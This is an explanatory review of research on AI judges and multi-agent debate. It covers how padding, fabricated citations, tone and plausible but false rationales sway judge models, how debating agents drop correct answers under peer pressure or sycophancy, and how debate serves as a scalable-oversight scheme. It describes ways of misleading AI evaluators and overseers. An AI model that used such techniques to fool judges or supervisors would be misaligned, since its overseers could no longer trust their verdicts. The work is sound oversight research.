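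Under the combined strategy, the length score rose for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a weaker preference for length does not explain these gains. The scoring criteria may have contributed to the rise, since padding can look like completeness or depth. When Lukassen and colleagues had models rate each criterion separately, padding slightly raised the ratings for depth and level of detail, while those for accuracy and relevance fell. But GPT-4o's length score rose almost as much with step-by-step reasoning alone, so the criteria cannot be the whole explanation.

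Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, each with a clearly better answer and a superficially appealing worse one. These are closer to the choice between a plain "Doha" and a well-argued "Dubai". Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on them from 74.0 to 87.0 percent, even though it moved the model's length score toward longer answers. A judge's preference between two equally good answers therefore appears to be a poor guide to how it will choose when one answer is clearly worse.

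The combined strategy worked badly for some judges on these pairs, lowering Llama's accuracy from 66.5 to 53.5 percent. Reversing the order alone also lowered the accuracy of all five judges. Soumik attributes this to the tie rule, which discards a correct verdict whenever the judge contradicts it in the other order. A system that must report one answer would then need another rule to break the tie.

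### Counting only the changes beyond chance

Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, using pairs from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. They compared two language models from CALM's original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. At the median, these cost 37 times less than a 2026 language model, which makes them attractive as selectors.

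The twelve tests cover features such as answer order, length, emotional tone, fabricated citations and claims about what most people prefer. A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt is identical, so Lukassen and colleagues also sent every original pair twice. CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and RR is the share that stay the same when the feature is added. The excess, *E* = CR − RR, is how much more often verdicts change when the feature is added than when the prompt is repeated.

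Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts on repetition, and a citation alone would change 20. If the two causes are independent, chance reverses about 2 of the citation's 20 changes and adds about 8 among the other 80 pairs. The test then shows 26 changes, and subtracting the 10 from repetition leaves an excess of 16, which is less than the true effect of 20. In general, if the feature alone changes a share *q* of verdicts, the excess under independence is *E* = *q*(2CR − 1), where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition. The measure can understate a bias but never overstates it, provided the feature does not make the judge more erratic. Lukassen and colleagues count a bias only if the 95 percent interval for the excess is entirely above 5 in 100.

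Correcting for verdicts that change on simple repetition can change which judge looks better. When the two answers swapped places, Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15 percent of its verdicts, and Clef, a decision model built on it, changed about 14 percent. But when the comparison was repeated without a swap, Qwen changed 9 percent and Clef changed none, so swapping added about 6 percentage points for Qwen and 14 for Clef.

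Every decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests. On average across the tests, the typical decision model changed 11.5 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for a typical 2026 language model. Judges have therefore not become steadily more robust since 2024. The order of the answers now hardly affects the language models, but how an answer is written still does.

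### Padding and broken arguments

Each original pair in the length test contains two answers to a school question. Both reach the correct result, but one explains it more clearly. A model then padded answers with redundant phrases such as "interestingly enough", adding no new information. The next table shows how often each language model chose the clearer answer before and after the padding. The last column covers another test, in which the clearer answer was given a nonsensical argument for the same correct result, so the judge should have switched to the other answer. It shows how many times per 100 pairs the judge failed to switch, corrected for chance.

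| Judge | Chose clearer answer, original pair | Other answer padded | Clearer answer padded | Broken arguments overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% | 2 |

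Padding either answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it. The five 2026 models were less likely to choose a padded answer, so they still have a length bias, but in the opposite direction. CALM's original test would not have detected this bias because it pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalises padding appears accurate.

Some of this penalty may be deserved, because padding makes a clear answer less clear and the judges had to pick the better answer, not just a correct one. They also had instructions to ignore length, which may have reduced any remaining preference for long answers. A selector with different instructions could behave differently.

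The last column shows that a judge can resist padding and still miss broken arguments. Padding on the less clear answer had almost no effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the model overlooked 10 of 100 broken arguments. The decision model Tev1 changed 1 verdict in 100 because of padding and overlooked 7 broken arguments. But the two judges that padding on the less clear answer affected most, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the decision model Clef Flash, also overlooked the most broken arguments.

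Even a judge with a perfect score on this test might miss the error in the Dubai chain. One of the test's broken arguments calculated a magazine's price by invoking the riddle of the Sphinx and dividing by a number of unicorn horns, and a false premise in an otherwise orderly argument is far harder to notice. The broken arguments also reached correct results, so the test cannot show whether a plausible argument would lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. Padding is an equally poor substitute for the Dubai chain, because it repeats what the answer already says, while the chain adds a false claim that appears to support the conclusion.

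### Citations, confidence and formatting on wrong answers

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge would choose a plain correct answer over an embellished wrong one. A model rewrote the wrong answers with fabricated citations and scholarly language, expressions of certainty, or professional mathematical formatting. The questions for the first two tests came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and those for the third came from a set of school mathematics problems. Each test had 500 pairs of answers, and the judge had to name the correct one without giving an explanation.

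In one formatting example, George has 200 bananas and 45 percent more pears than bananas. The correct solution, in plain text, gives 290 pears and a total of 490 fruits. The wrong solution uses 45 percent of 200, or 90, as the number of pears and gives a total of 290 fruits. It has a heading for each step, typeset equations, and a box around the result.

Confidence and formatting rarely misled the judges. When the wrong answer was confidently worded, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct one 99.0 percent of the time, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent and Google's open model Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent. When the wrong answer was well formatted, the judges' accuracy ranged from 91.2 to 97.6 percent. Soumik's judges strongly preferred markdown when the content was the same, but in these tests the better-formatted answer was wrong, and the judges rarely chose it.

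Fabricated authority was much more effective at misleading the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8 percent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2 percent and Gemma 4 51.0 percent. Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the same pairs without the fabricated authority, so the judges might have made some of these errors anyway. They probably wouldn't have made most of them, because Gemma 4 did far better in the confidence test, which drew on the same benchmark.

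The citations may not be the only cause, because the rewriting also made the correct answers more casual or hesitant, with phrases such as "not totally sure though". Tone can make a correct answer lose. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the clearer of two correct answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical 2026 language model chose it 30 percent of the time, down from 97 percent.

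Their own test of fabricated citations had the opposite result. It used pairs in which one answer was preferred but not necessarily correct. A citation on the worse answer raised the accuracy of the typical 2026 language model from 67 to 89 percent, and one on the better answer lowered it to 31 percent. These judges penalized answers with a fabricated citation, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo still favored them.

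How the citation is presented may explain the conflict. Lukassen and colleagues appended theirs in brackets, and some were absurd, such as a Nelson Mandela quotation supporting the claim that a bird leaves its nest. Yin and colleagues had the false claim rewritten as a study's finding, in one natural sentence. Yin's judges also gave no explanation, while Lukassen's language models wrote a short one before the verdict. The two studies used different models and questions too, so a single experiment would have to vary these conditions to show which one matters.

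### Warning the judge or asking it to look again

Yin and colleagues tested two remedies that need no training. The simpler one adds a warning to the judge's instructions. The warning about authority bias is that references and jargon don't make an answer more correct, and that a casual or hesitant answer may still be right. In the other remedy, self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, writes an analysis of whether that choice shows signs of a named bias, and then decides again with the analysis in view. The table also includes a test of length on school mathematics.

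| Feature | Judge | Standard instructions | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

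Gemma 4's result on length under standard instructions suggests that some smaller models of 2026 may still favour long wrong answers. The warning didn't help it, but a second look corrected most of the errors. Gemma 4 may have used the second look to check the mathematics, in which case the gain would have little to do with awareness of bias. Naming the bias did help Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy on length was 94.8 percent when the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias" and 98.6 percent when it named length. Accuracy was 97.8 percent with a prompt that defined all seven biases in the study without identifying the one that applied, which is encouraging for systems where no one can know in advance how a wrong answer will mislead.

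For authority, the warning worked better than self-debiasing. Of the 106 errors Claude Opus 4.6 made under standard instructions, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing only 28. In one case, the question was which link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and Claude chose an answer stating that the paper had documented a link with vaccination. Claude wrote in its analysis that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed no link, but it still found no bias, because the answer addressed the question more directly than the hesitant correct one. A judge can identify a falsehood and still keep its verdict if it is asked only whether bias caused its choice.

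Yin and colleagues also tried a separate model trained to detect four other kinds of bias. This model lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of judge and new bias, while self-debiasing raised accuracy in all nine.

How much either remedy would help in practice is uncertain, because the decorated answer in these tests was always wrong, and a judge could score 100 percent by always choosing the plainer one. The warning may have made the judges look past the citations to the facts, or it may have made them avoid answers with citations. Avoiding citations would be harmful when the references are genuine, since a judge could reject a well-sourced "Doha" in favor of an unsourced "Dubai". Lukassen and colleagues found this kind of reversal in 2026 judges that had received no warning about citations. They recommend that benchmarks test each feature on both the correct answer and the wrong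 one in turn.

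## Agents that hear a peer argue for a wrong answer

In multi-agent debate, the agents that propose answers also read one another's reasoning and may change their answers before the system makes its final choice. Most of the judges described so far had no answer of their own to change. Suppose two of three agents answer "Doha" and the third offers the Dubai chain. If one of the two switches after reading it, a majority vote returns Dubai instead of Doha. If both switch, the correct answer never reaches the selector, so the error would not count as a selection failure even though incorrect reasoning caused it.

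### One round of debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used a common form of the procedure, in which each agent first answers the question alone and summarises its reasoning in bullet points. In each round of debate, the system gives each agent the question, its own previous response and the other agents' responses. The prompt asks the agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine all the solutions and give an updated answer. Because the agents reply at the same time, each reacts to the previous round, so two agents that disagree can swap answers. After two rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer.

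Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the vote after debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on everyday-knowledge questions, in seven on academic questions and in four on school mathematics. Many of the differences were small enough to be noise, but the accuracy of one group, with two Mistral agents and one Llama agent, fell from 40 to 28 percent on the academic questions. Across the experiments, more agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one than the other way round. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the other two shared it.

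These results do not show why the agents changed their answers. Some may have changed only because they had to answer again. Others may have conformed to their peers' answers or been persuaded by their peers' reasons.

### Separating persuasion from conformity

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates these causes by asking the same agent to answer again from the same starting point under three conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and the experiment used 1,040 of those, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

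In 1,923 of the 5,200 pairs, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In another 960, it kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. In 487 more, the agent kept its answer in both of those conditions and adopted a peer's answer only when it could also read the reasoning. In most of the remaining pairs, the agent never changed its answer. The table shows the outcomes of these changes.

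| When the agent changed | Changes | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 38% | 24% | 39% |
| On seeing peers' answers | 960 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Only on reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 30% | 34% | 36% |

New errors outnumbered corrections only among the changes that required reasoning, by 166 to 146. A gap of 20 could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that reasoning misled these agents about as often as it helped them.

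The count of 487 is a rough measure of persuasion. An agent that would have followed its peers' answers anyway falls into the middle row, even if their reasoning would also have convinced it. GPT-4o's answers also vary between calls with identical prompts. When it answered the same 198 graduate-level science questions three times, about 22 percent of the pairs of answers differed. Some of the 487 changes to a peer's answer may therefore be random.

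Of the initially wrong agents that kept their answer on reconsidering, 49 percent had no peer with the correct answer, so better judgement about their peers could not have corrected them. The next table excludes those agents and shows how often correct agents adopted a wrong answer and how often wrong agents adopted the correct one, by how many of the four peers shared the agent's own answer.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Correct to wrong, answers only | Correct to wrong, with reasoning | Wrong to correct, answers only | Wrong to correct, with reasoning |
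|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| 1 | 42% | 61% | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 19% | 15% |

Peers' reasoning made the largest difference to agents with little or no support. In 94 of 98 cases, a correct agent abandoned its answer after reading four responses, none of which argued for it. All 98 agents had kept their answers when they reconsidered on their own. When three of the four peers agreed with the correct agent, the fourth's reasoning had almost no effect. Persuasion and popularity therefore worked together here, and a correct answer that only one agent holds is likely to be lost before a selector can see it.

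Most of this movement did not show up in the final vote. On the questions where the agents disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone and 45.9 percent after reading the peers' reasoning. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35 percent of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning turned 107 wrong majorities into correct ones and 107 correct majorities into wrong ones, and it used 57 percent more tokens.

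### One peer with a fixed wrong answer

A second experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* gives the agent a single peer, which removes the influence of how many peers support each answer. The prompt states that the agent previously gave the correct answer. The peer then proposes a fixed wrong answer, either alone or with one of three additions: an assertion that it is correct, generic text that does not solve the problem, or a plausible but wrong rationale for that question. GPT-5.4 wrote the rationales. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

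| What the peer provides | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates do not describe ordinary debates. The cases come from questions on which a GPT-4o agent appeared to have abandoned a correct answer after reading its peers' reasoning, so the sample favours questions on which GPT-4o is easy to mislead. The other two models received the same cases, and their rates may be lower partly because the cases were not chosen for those models' weaknesses. In about half the cases, the "previous answer" was also invented, because the agent had originally given a different one.

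GPT-4o adopted the peer's wrong answer in 64 percent of cases when it saw only the answer, and adding the rationale raised this by 23 points. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often with a specific rationale than with generic text, by 9 points for GPT-4o, 18 for Qwen3-Plus and 25 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The specific rationales were about 100 tokens longer, so length could have contributed. Length cannot be the main cause for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which followed the peer less often when generic text made the message about 130 tokens longer. Cai and colleagues found a similar difference between generic and specific explanations in judges of answers about images.

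The effect of generic text on GPT-4o was less stable. In a repetition with other materials, generic text raised adoption by only 2 points over the bare answer, while the specific rationale added another 12. Specific rationales also had more effect than generic text when another model, Qwen3-Max, wrote them. A specific but false argument therefore adds influence beyond that of the wrong answer and the appearance of an explanation.

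### The stated answer and the reasoning behind it

A debate message usually contains both an answer and an argument. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of each separately. The study tested three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. When an agent had answered *X* and its peer had answered *Y*, the study calculated the margin *m* = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*), where *p* is the probability that the agent now gives each answer. A higher margin means the agent more strongly prefers the peer's answer to its own earlier one.

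The agent saw either only the line with the peer's final answer or only the reasoning without that line. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, multiplying the odds of *Y* over *X* by about 1.8. The reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. The reasoning's share of the sum of the two effects was 69 percent for this model and 60 percent for Gemma.

This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o debates, in which twice as many agents changed their answers on seeing peers' answers alone as changed only after reading the reasoning. But the two studies measured the effect of reasoning differently. The GPT-4o study attributed to reasoning only the changes that had not already happened when agents saw the answers, whereas Batra and colleagues tested answers and reasoning separately. Their reasoning condition also removed only the final line, and an argument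 usually reveals which answer it supports. The 69 percent is not a rate of being misled, because it counts movement towards a peer's answer whether or not that answer was right.

In a second test, Batra and colleagues examined the explanations agents write after switching answers. They made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answer in debate, 65 percent already gave the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22 percent of those that changed while reflecting alone. Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern, though the gap was smaller for Llama (52 against 35 percent).

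A selector that reads the candidates after a debate should therefore be careful about counting their rationales as separate evidence. If an agent read the Dubai chain and immediately settled on "Dubai", its rationale probably elaborates on the chain rather than checking it, so the selector would see two detailed arguments that both come from the same chain.

The same study shows how much debate reduces the independence that voting relies on. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents correct errors as well as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters would. This equals three voters if the agents' errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of separate reflection. After three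 rounds, debating agents were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that reflected separately, depending on the model.

Even so, debate raised majority accuracy by about one point over the initial vote for two of the models, while the gain for Llama was too small to distinguish from zero. The loss of independence matters most in a system that treats agreement as a sign of reliability, such as one that skips a further check when all the agents agree.

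A debate between judges can go wrong in the same way. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave three small models the reference answer and had them debate whether a student's solution was correct. No panel was more accurate than its strongest member working alone. The best panel reached 87.0 percent accuracy, while its strongest member reached 87.8 percent without debate. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the critique step can spread a confident wrong verdict to a judge that had been right.

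### Who makes the objection, and when

An agent in a debate has already given an answer when it reads the opposing argument, while a selector usually sees both answers together. Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared these situations in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, and balanced the pairs so that the model under test had been right in about half of them. They then showed that model the other model's response, either as a user's objection in the next turn of a conversation or side by side with its original response for it to judge.

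The objection contained either the other model's full reasoning, the reasoning with half of its sentences removed, or only the final answer. The models were more likely to accept an objection that included detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. They were also more likely to accept the opposing response when it was presented as a user's objection than when it appeared in the side-by-side comparison. The reasoning was another model's ordinary output, not text designed to deceive, so it resembles what agents read in a debate.

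A casual remark such as "The answer should be C", with little or no justification, swayed the models more than a formal critique did. This is closer to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, than to persuasion. Developers train chat models to please users, so another agent may have less influence than a user who says the same thing. Batra and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction among their agents. When they swapped the labels on two responses without changing the text, all three models moved towards whichever response the prompt presented as their own.

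Descriptions of the peer also had an effect. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, changing a peer's stated track record from poor to strong raised the margin towards the peer's answer by 0.56 to 1.91, depending on the model. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public raised it by 0.01 to 0.79. When a debate assigns roles to its agents, they can therefore defer to a peer's role as well as respond to its arguments.

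### Agents that rarely changed their answers

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), agents replied to one another's arguments in turn, stating their choice each time, and rarely changed it. In debates between two agents, they switched options in only 4.1 to 5.2 percent of turns. Over whole debates, including some with three agents, 92.2 to 96.6 percent of final answers were the same as the first. With full reasoning, by contrast, the GPT-4o agents changed their answers in 51 percent of cases.

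Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. The 51 percent covers only questions on which the GPT-4o agents disagreed. If agents never change their answers when all five agree, the same changes would amount to about 11 percent of all answers. Qian counted turns whether or not the agents disagreed, and an agent that already shares its peer's view has no other answer to adopt. The agents in that study mostly agreed. Without an instruction about tone, they reported strong agreement with 65 to 92 percent of the messages they answered.

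The tasks were also different. Qian used 50 survey questions about political and social issues, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. These questions have no correct answer, so a changed answer was neither a correction nor an error, and there was no fact that a false premise could contradict.

Newer models may also be less likely to change their answers. Qian tested GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling, all of which reasoned before each reply. But newer models vary widely. On the MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent.

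In a further experiment, Qian secretly instructed one agent to argue against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The agents that received these arguments changed their choice in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent when the debate continued normally, so a lack of disagreement does not fully explain why agents rarely switch. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, generally kept its answer but endorsed its own earlier statement less strongly after the opposing argument. Its endorsement was 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.8 after neutral filler.

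Qian suggests that agents with the same prompt and knowledge seldom have anything new to tell one another. When agents did concede, a peer had sometimes pointed out something they had overlooked, such as how people ordinarily read the survey question. A wrong rationale on a factual matter does introduce something new, a false claim that the agent reading it may be unable to check. The low switching rate is therefore good evidence that opposition alone does not change these models' answers, but weak evidence that they would resist the Dubai chain. Testing that would require giving the same models a specific wrong rationale on questions with known answers.

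### Telling agents to value correctness

If agents give up correct answers to agree with their peers, rewarding correct answers might stop them. Wynn and colleagues took this idea from political surveys, in which paying people for correct answers makes their factual beliefs less partisan. They told each agent that it would receive a fixed payoff for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. The prompt did not significantly reduce the number of agents that switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and in many cases the number rose.

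The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what training with a real reward would do. Such a prompt may have little effect, because although it gives agents a motive not to switch just to fit in, an agent convinced by a false argument would expect to earn the payoff by switching.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, telling agents to think independently worked well on the correct agents most at risk of following their peers into error. It cut these harmful changes by 13.6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. However, the researchers needed the answer key to find those agents. When they chose agents using only a prediction of who was likely to follow a peer, the instruction reduced harmful changes by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. The prediction could identify agents likely to change their minds, but not whether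 they would be right to do so.

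## Judges of a debate in which one side defends a falsehood

When agents debate and then vote, each one both argues and decides. In another form of debate, one model argues for the true answer, a second argues for a false one, and a separate judge with no answer of its own to defend reads both arguments and decides. On the question about Qatar, one debater would defend "Doha" and the other "Dubai", and each could attack the other's case before the judge chose.

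Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A person who could not answer a question alone might still be able to tell which of two experts had the better argument.

### The hope and the objection

Debate rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A debater that says Qatar's capital is Dubai must keep all its later claims consistent with that, while its opponent has to find only one claim that fails. If opponents can reliably expose lies, a debater that wants to win does best by telling the truth. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that, in the original design, the judge has to assess only one part of an argument to settle the whole debate. The opponent's job is to direct the judge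 to that part.

One objection to debate is that the opponent of a false argument may be unable to find the error in it. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If it picks a step at random for the judge to check, the step will be sound 99 times out of 100. It can insist that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument of that length, and the judge could not tell which complaint was valid. Beth Barnes wrote about this problem in 2020, calling it "obfuscated arguments".

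The Dubai chain is too short to hide an error in this way. Most arguments in the experiments below were also short, no more than 300 words per turn. These experiments can show whether persuasive writing misleads a judge, but not how often a very long argument would hide an error from everyone.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The two debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only their arguments and the passages they quoted. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words each.

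In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The adviser defended the correct answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50 percent. The adviser could write up to 300 words per turn, which gave the judge about as much to read as in a debate. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

| Help available to the judge | Language-model judge | Human judges |
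|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate helped both kinds of judge, but a model that read the whole story for itself did better still, at 92.5 percent.

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each and using the one that another model rated most convincing. With a single adviser, this lowered the judge's accuracy, because the extra persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than correct ones. In debates it raised accuracy, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from it than its opponent. Part of this advantage may come from honesty training. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, but honesty training would not lead a model to concede if it had mistakenly judged its answer to be correct.

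The hidden story makes these results hard to apply to most selecting models, which can see everything the candidates saw. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In three reading tasks, only the debaters could see the article. In six other tasks, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

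Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser on every type of task. Whether a debate was better than no help depended mainly on whether an article was hidden from the judge. In the reading tasks, where it was, three of the four judges did better with a debate than without help, though all four did best when they could read the article themselves. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from the debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small model Gemma 7B did better answering alone.

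Gemini 1.5 Pro's result is the most relevant to a system whose selector is as capable as its candidates. The debaters were copies of the judge, so they probably provided little information that the judge lacked, but one of them did give it a well-argued case for the wrong answer.

### Advisers that choose their own side

The researchers assigned the advisers in these comparisons an answer to argue for, but an agent in an ordinary multi-agent system defends the answer it considers correct. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by examining only the cases in which the adviser was assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. Its direct answers were correct on 88 percent of the reading questions, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of the image questions.

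Judges found the adviser about as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the correct one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected correct ones somewhat more often.

Whether adding an opponent improves the judge's overall accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the adviser chooses correctly. If the opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by *a* percentage points on those questions and raises it by *b* points on the rest, overall accuracy changes by (1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*. When the adviser is right 84 percent of the time, the opponent helps only if the gain *b* is more than 5.25 times the loss *a*. At 88 percent, the gain must be more than 7.3 times the loss. On the reading tasks, the gain was too small, and judges were more accurate overall without the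 opponent.

An experiment on people produced a similar result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 participants to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75 percent of them. Participants knew the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading these arguments improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, but gave them no overall advantage.

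In a second experiment, participants could check GPT-4's answers online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A judge with access to outside evidence may therefore still miss an error.

### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) studied debates in which neither side could reply to the other. One model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms, while another argued forcefully for a false answer without admitting any doubt. A third read both arguments in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model played all three roles, and the experiment covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Both sides had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 in steps of 30.

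Agarwal and Khanna weighted each debate by the judge's confidence, *c*, so that errors would count for more when the judge was confident. *c* is the product of two measures. The first is the judge's own confidence rating divided by 5. The second is the larger of the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible verdicts, after scaling them to add up to 1. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give *c* = 4/5 × 0.92 = 0.736. The weighted measure is the sum of *c* over the debates that the false side won, divided by the sum of *c* over all debates.

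For example, suppose a judge hears four debates. It chooses the false side once, with confidence 0.736, and the true side three times, with confidence 0.4 each time. The false side has won 25 percent of the debates, but the weighted measure is 0.736/(0.736 + 1.2), or 38 percent. If the judge's confidence had been 0.9 in each correct verdict, the measure would have been 21 percent. A value above the plain error rate therefore means that the judge was more confident when it was wrong. The weighted measure alone cannot distinguish a few confident errors from many hesitant ones.

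Agarwal and Khanna plot this measure but give no exact figures for how often the false side won. For most of the models, the measure was lowest when each side could write 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, it rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. The curve was mildly U-shaped for the Llama and Granite models. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little to work with, while long ones contain more emotive language. The results don't show that a false argument becomes steadily more persuasive as it gets longer. Both sides always had the same word limit, so the results also provide little evidence about how a detailed falsehood fares against a short truth.

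It is also unclear how many errors the arguments caused. One question asks for the Spanish football club with "Real" in its name and a white-and-black kit that helped to found La Liga. The correct answer is Real Union, but the false side argued for Real Madrid. A small model might choose the more famous club without reading any argument, and the experiment never tested the judge with only the two answers. The true side never argued forcefully, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a forceful tone from the appeal of a popular misconception.

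### Detective stories with one side embellished

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving the same styles to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges, who had not read the story, saw each side recount the case, make its accusation and then rebut the other side. The debaters could interpret the story's facts but not invent new ones.

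There was one plain debate for each story and 64 altered versions, in which one side used one of four styles:

- In the anchoring style, the debater kept returning to one early piece of evidence and measured everything else against it.
- In the fallacy style, it used a flawed form of reasoning, such as presenting two possibilities as the only ones.
- In the jargon style, it described ordinary facts in legal or technical language.
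- In the verbose style, it gave an additional reason for its position, with supporting facts.

The judges were 369 people, each of whom read one debate and received a small bonus for identifying the culprit. The table shows how far each style moved verdicts toward the side that used it.

| Style | Shift toward that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
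| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbose | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
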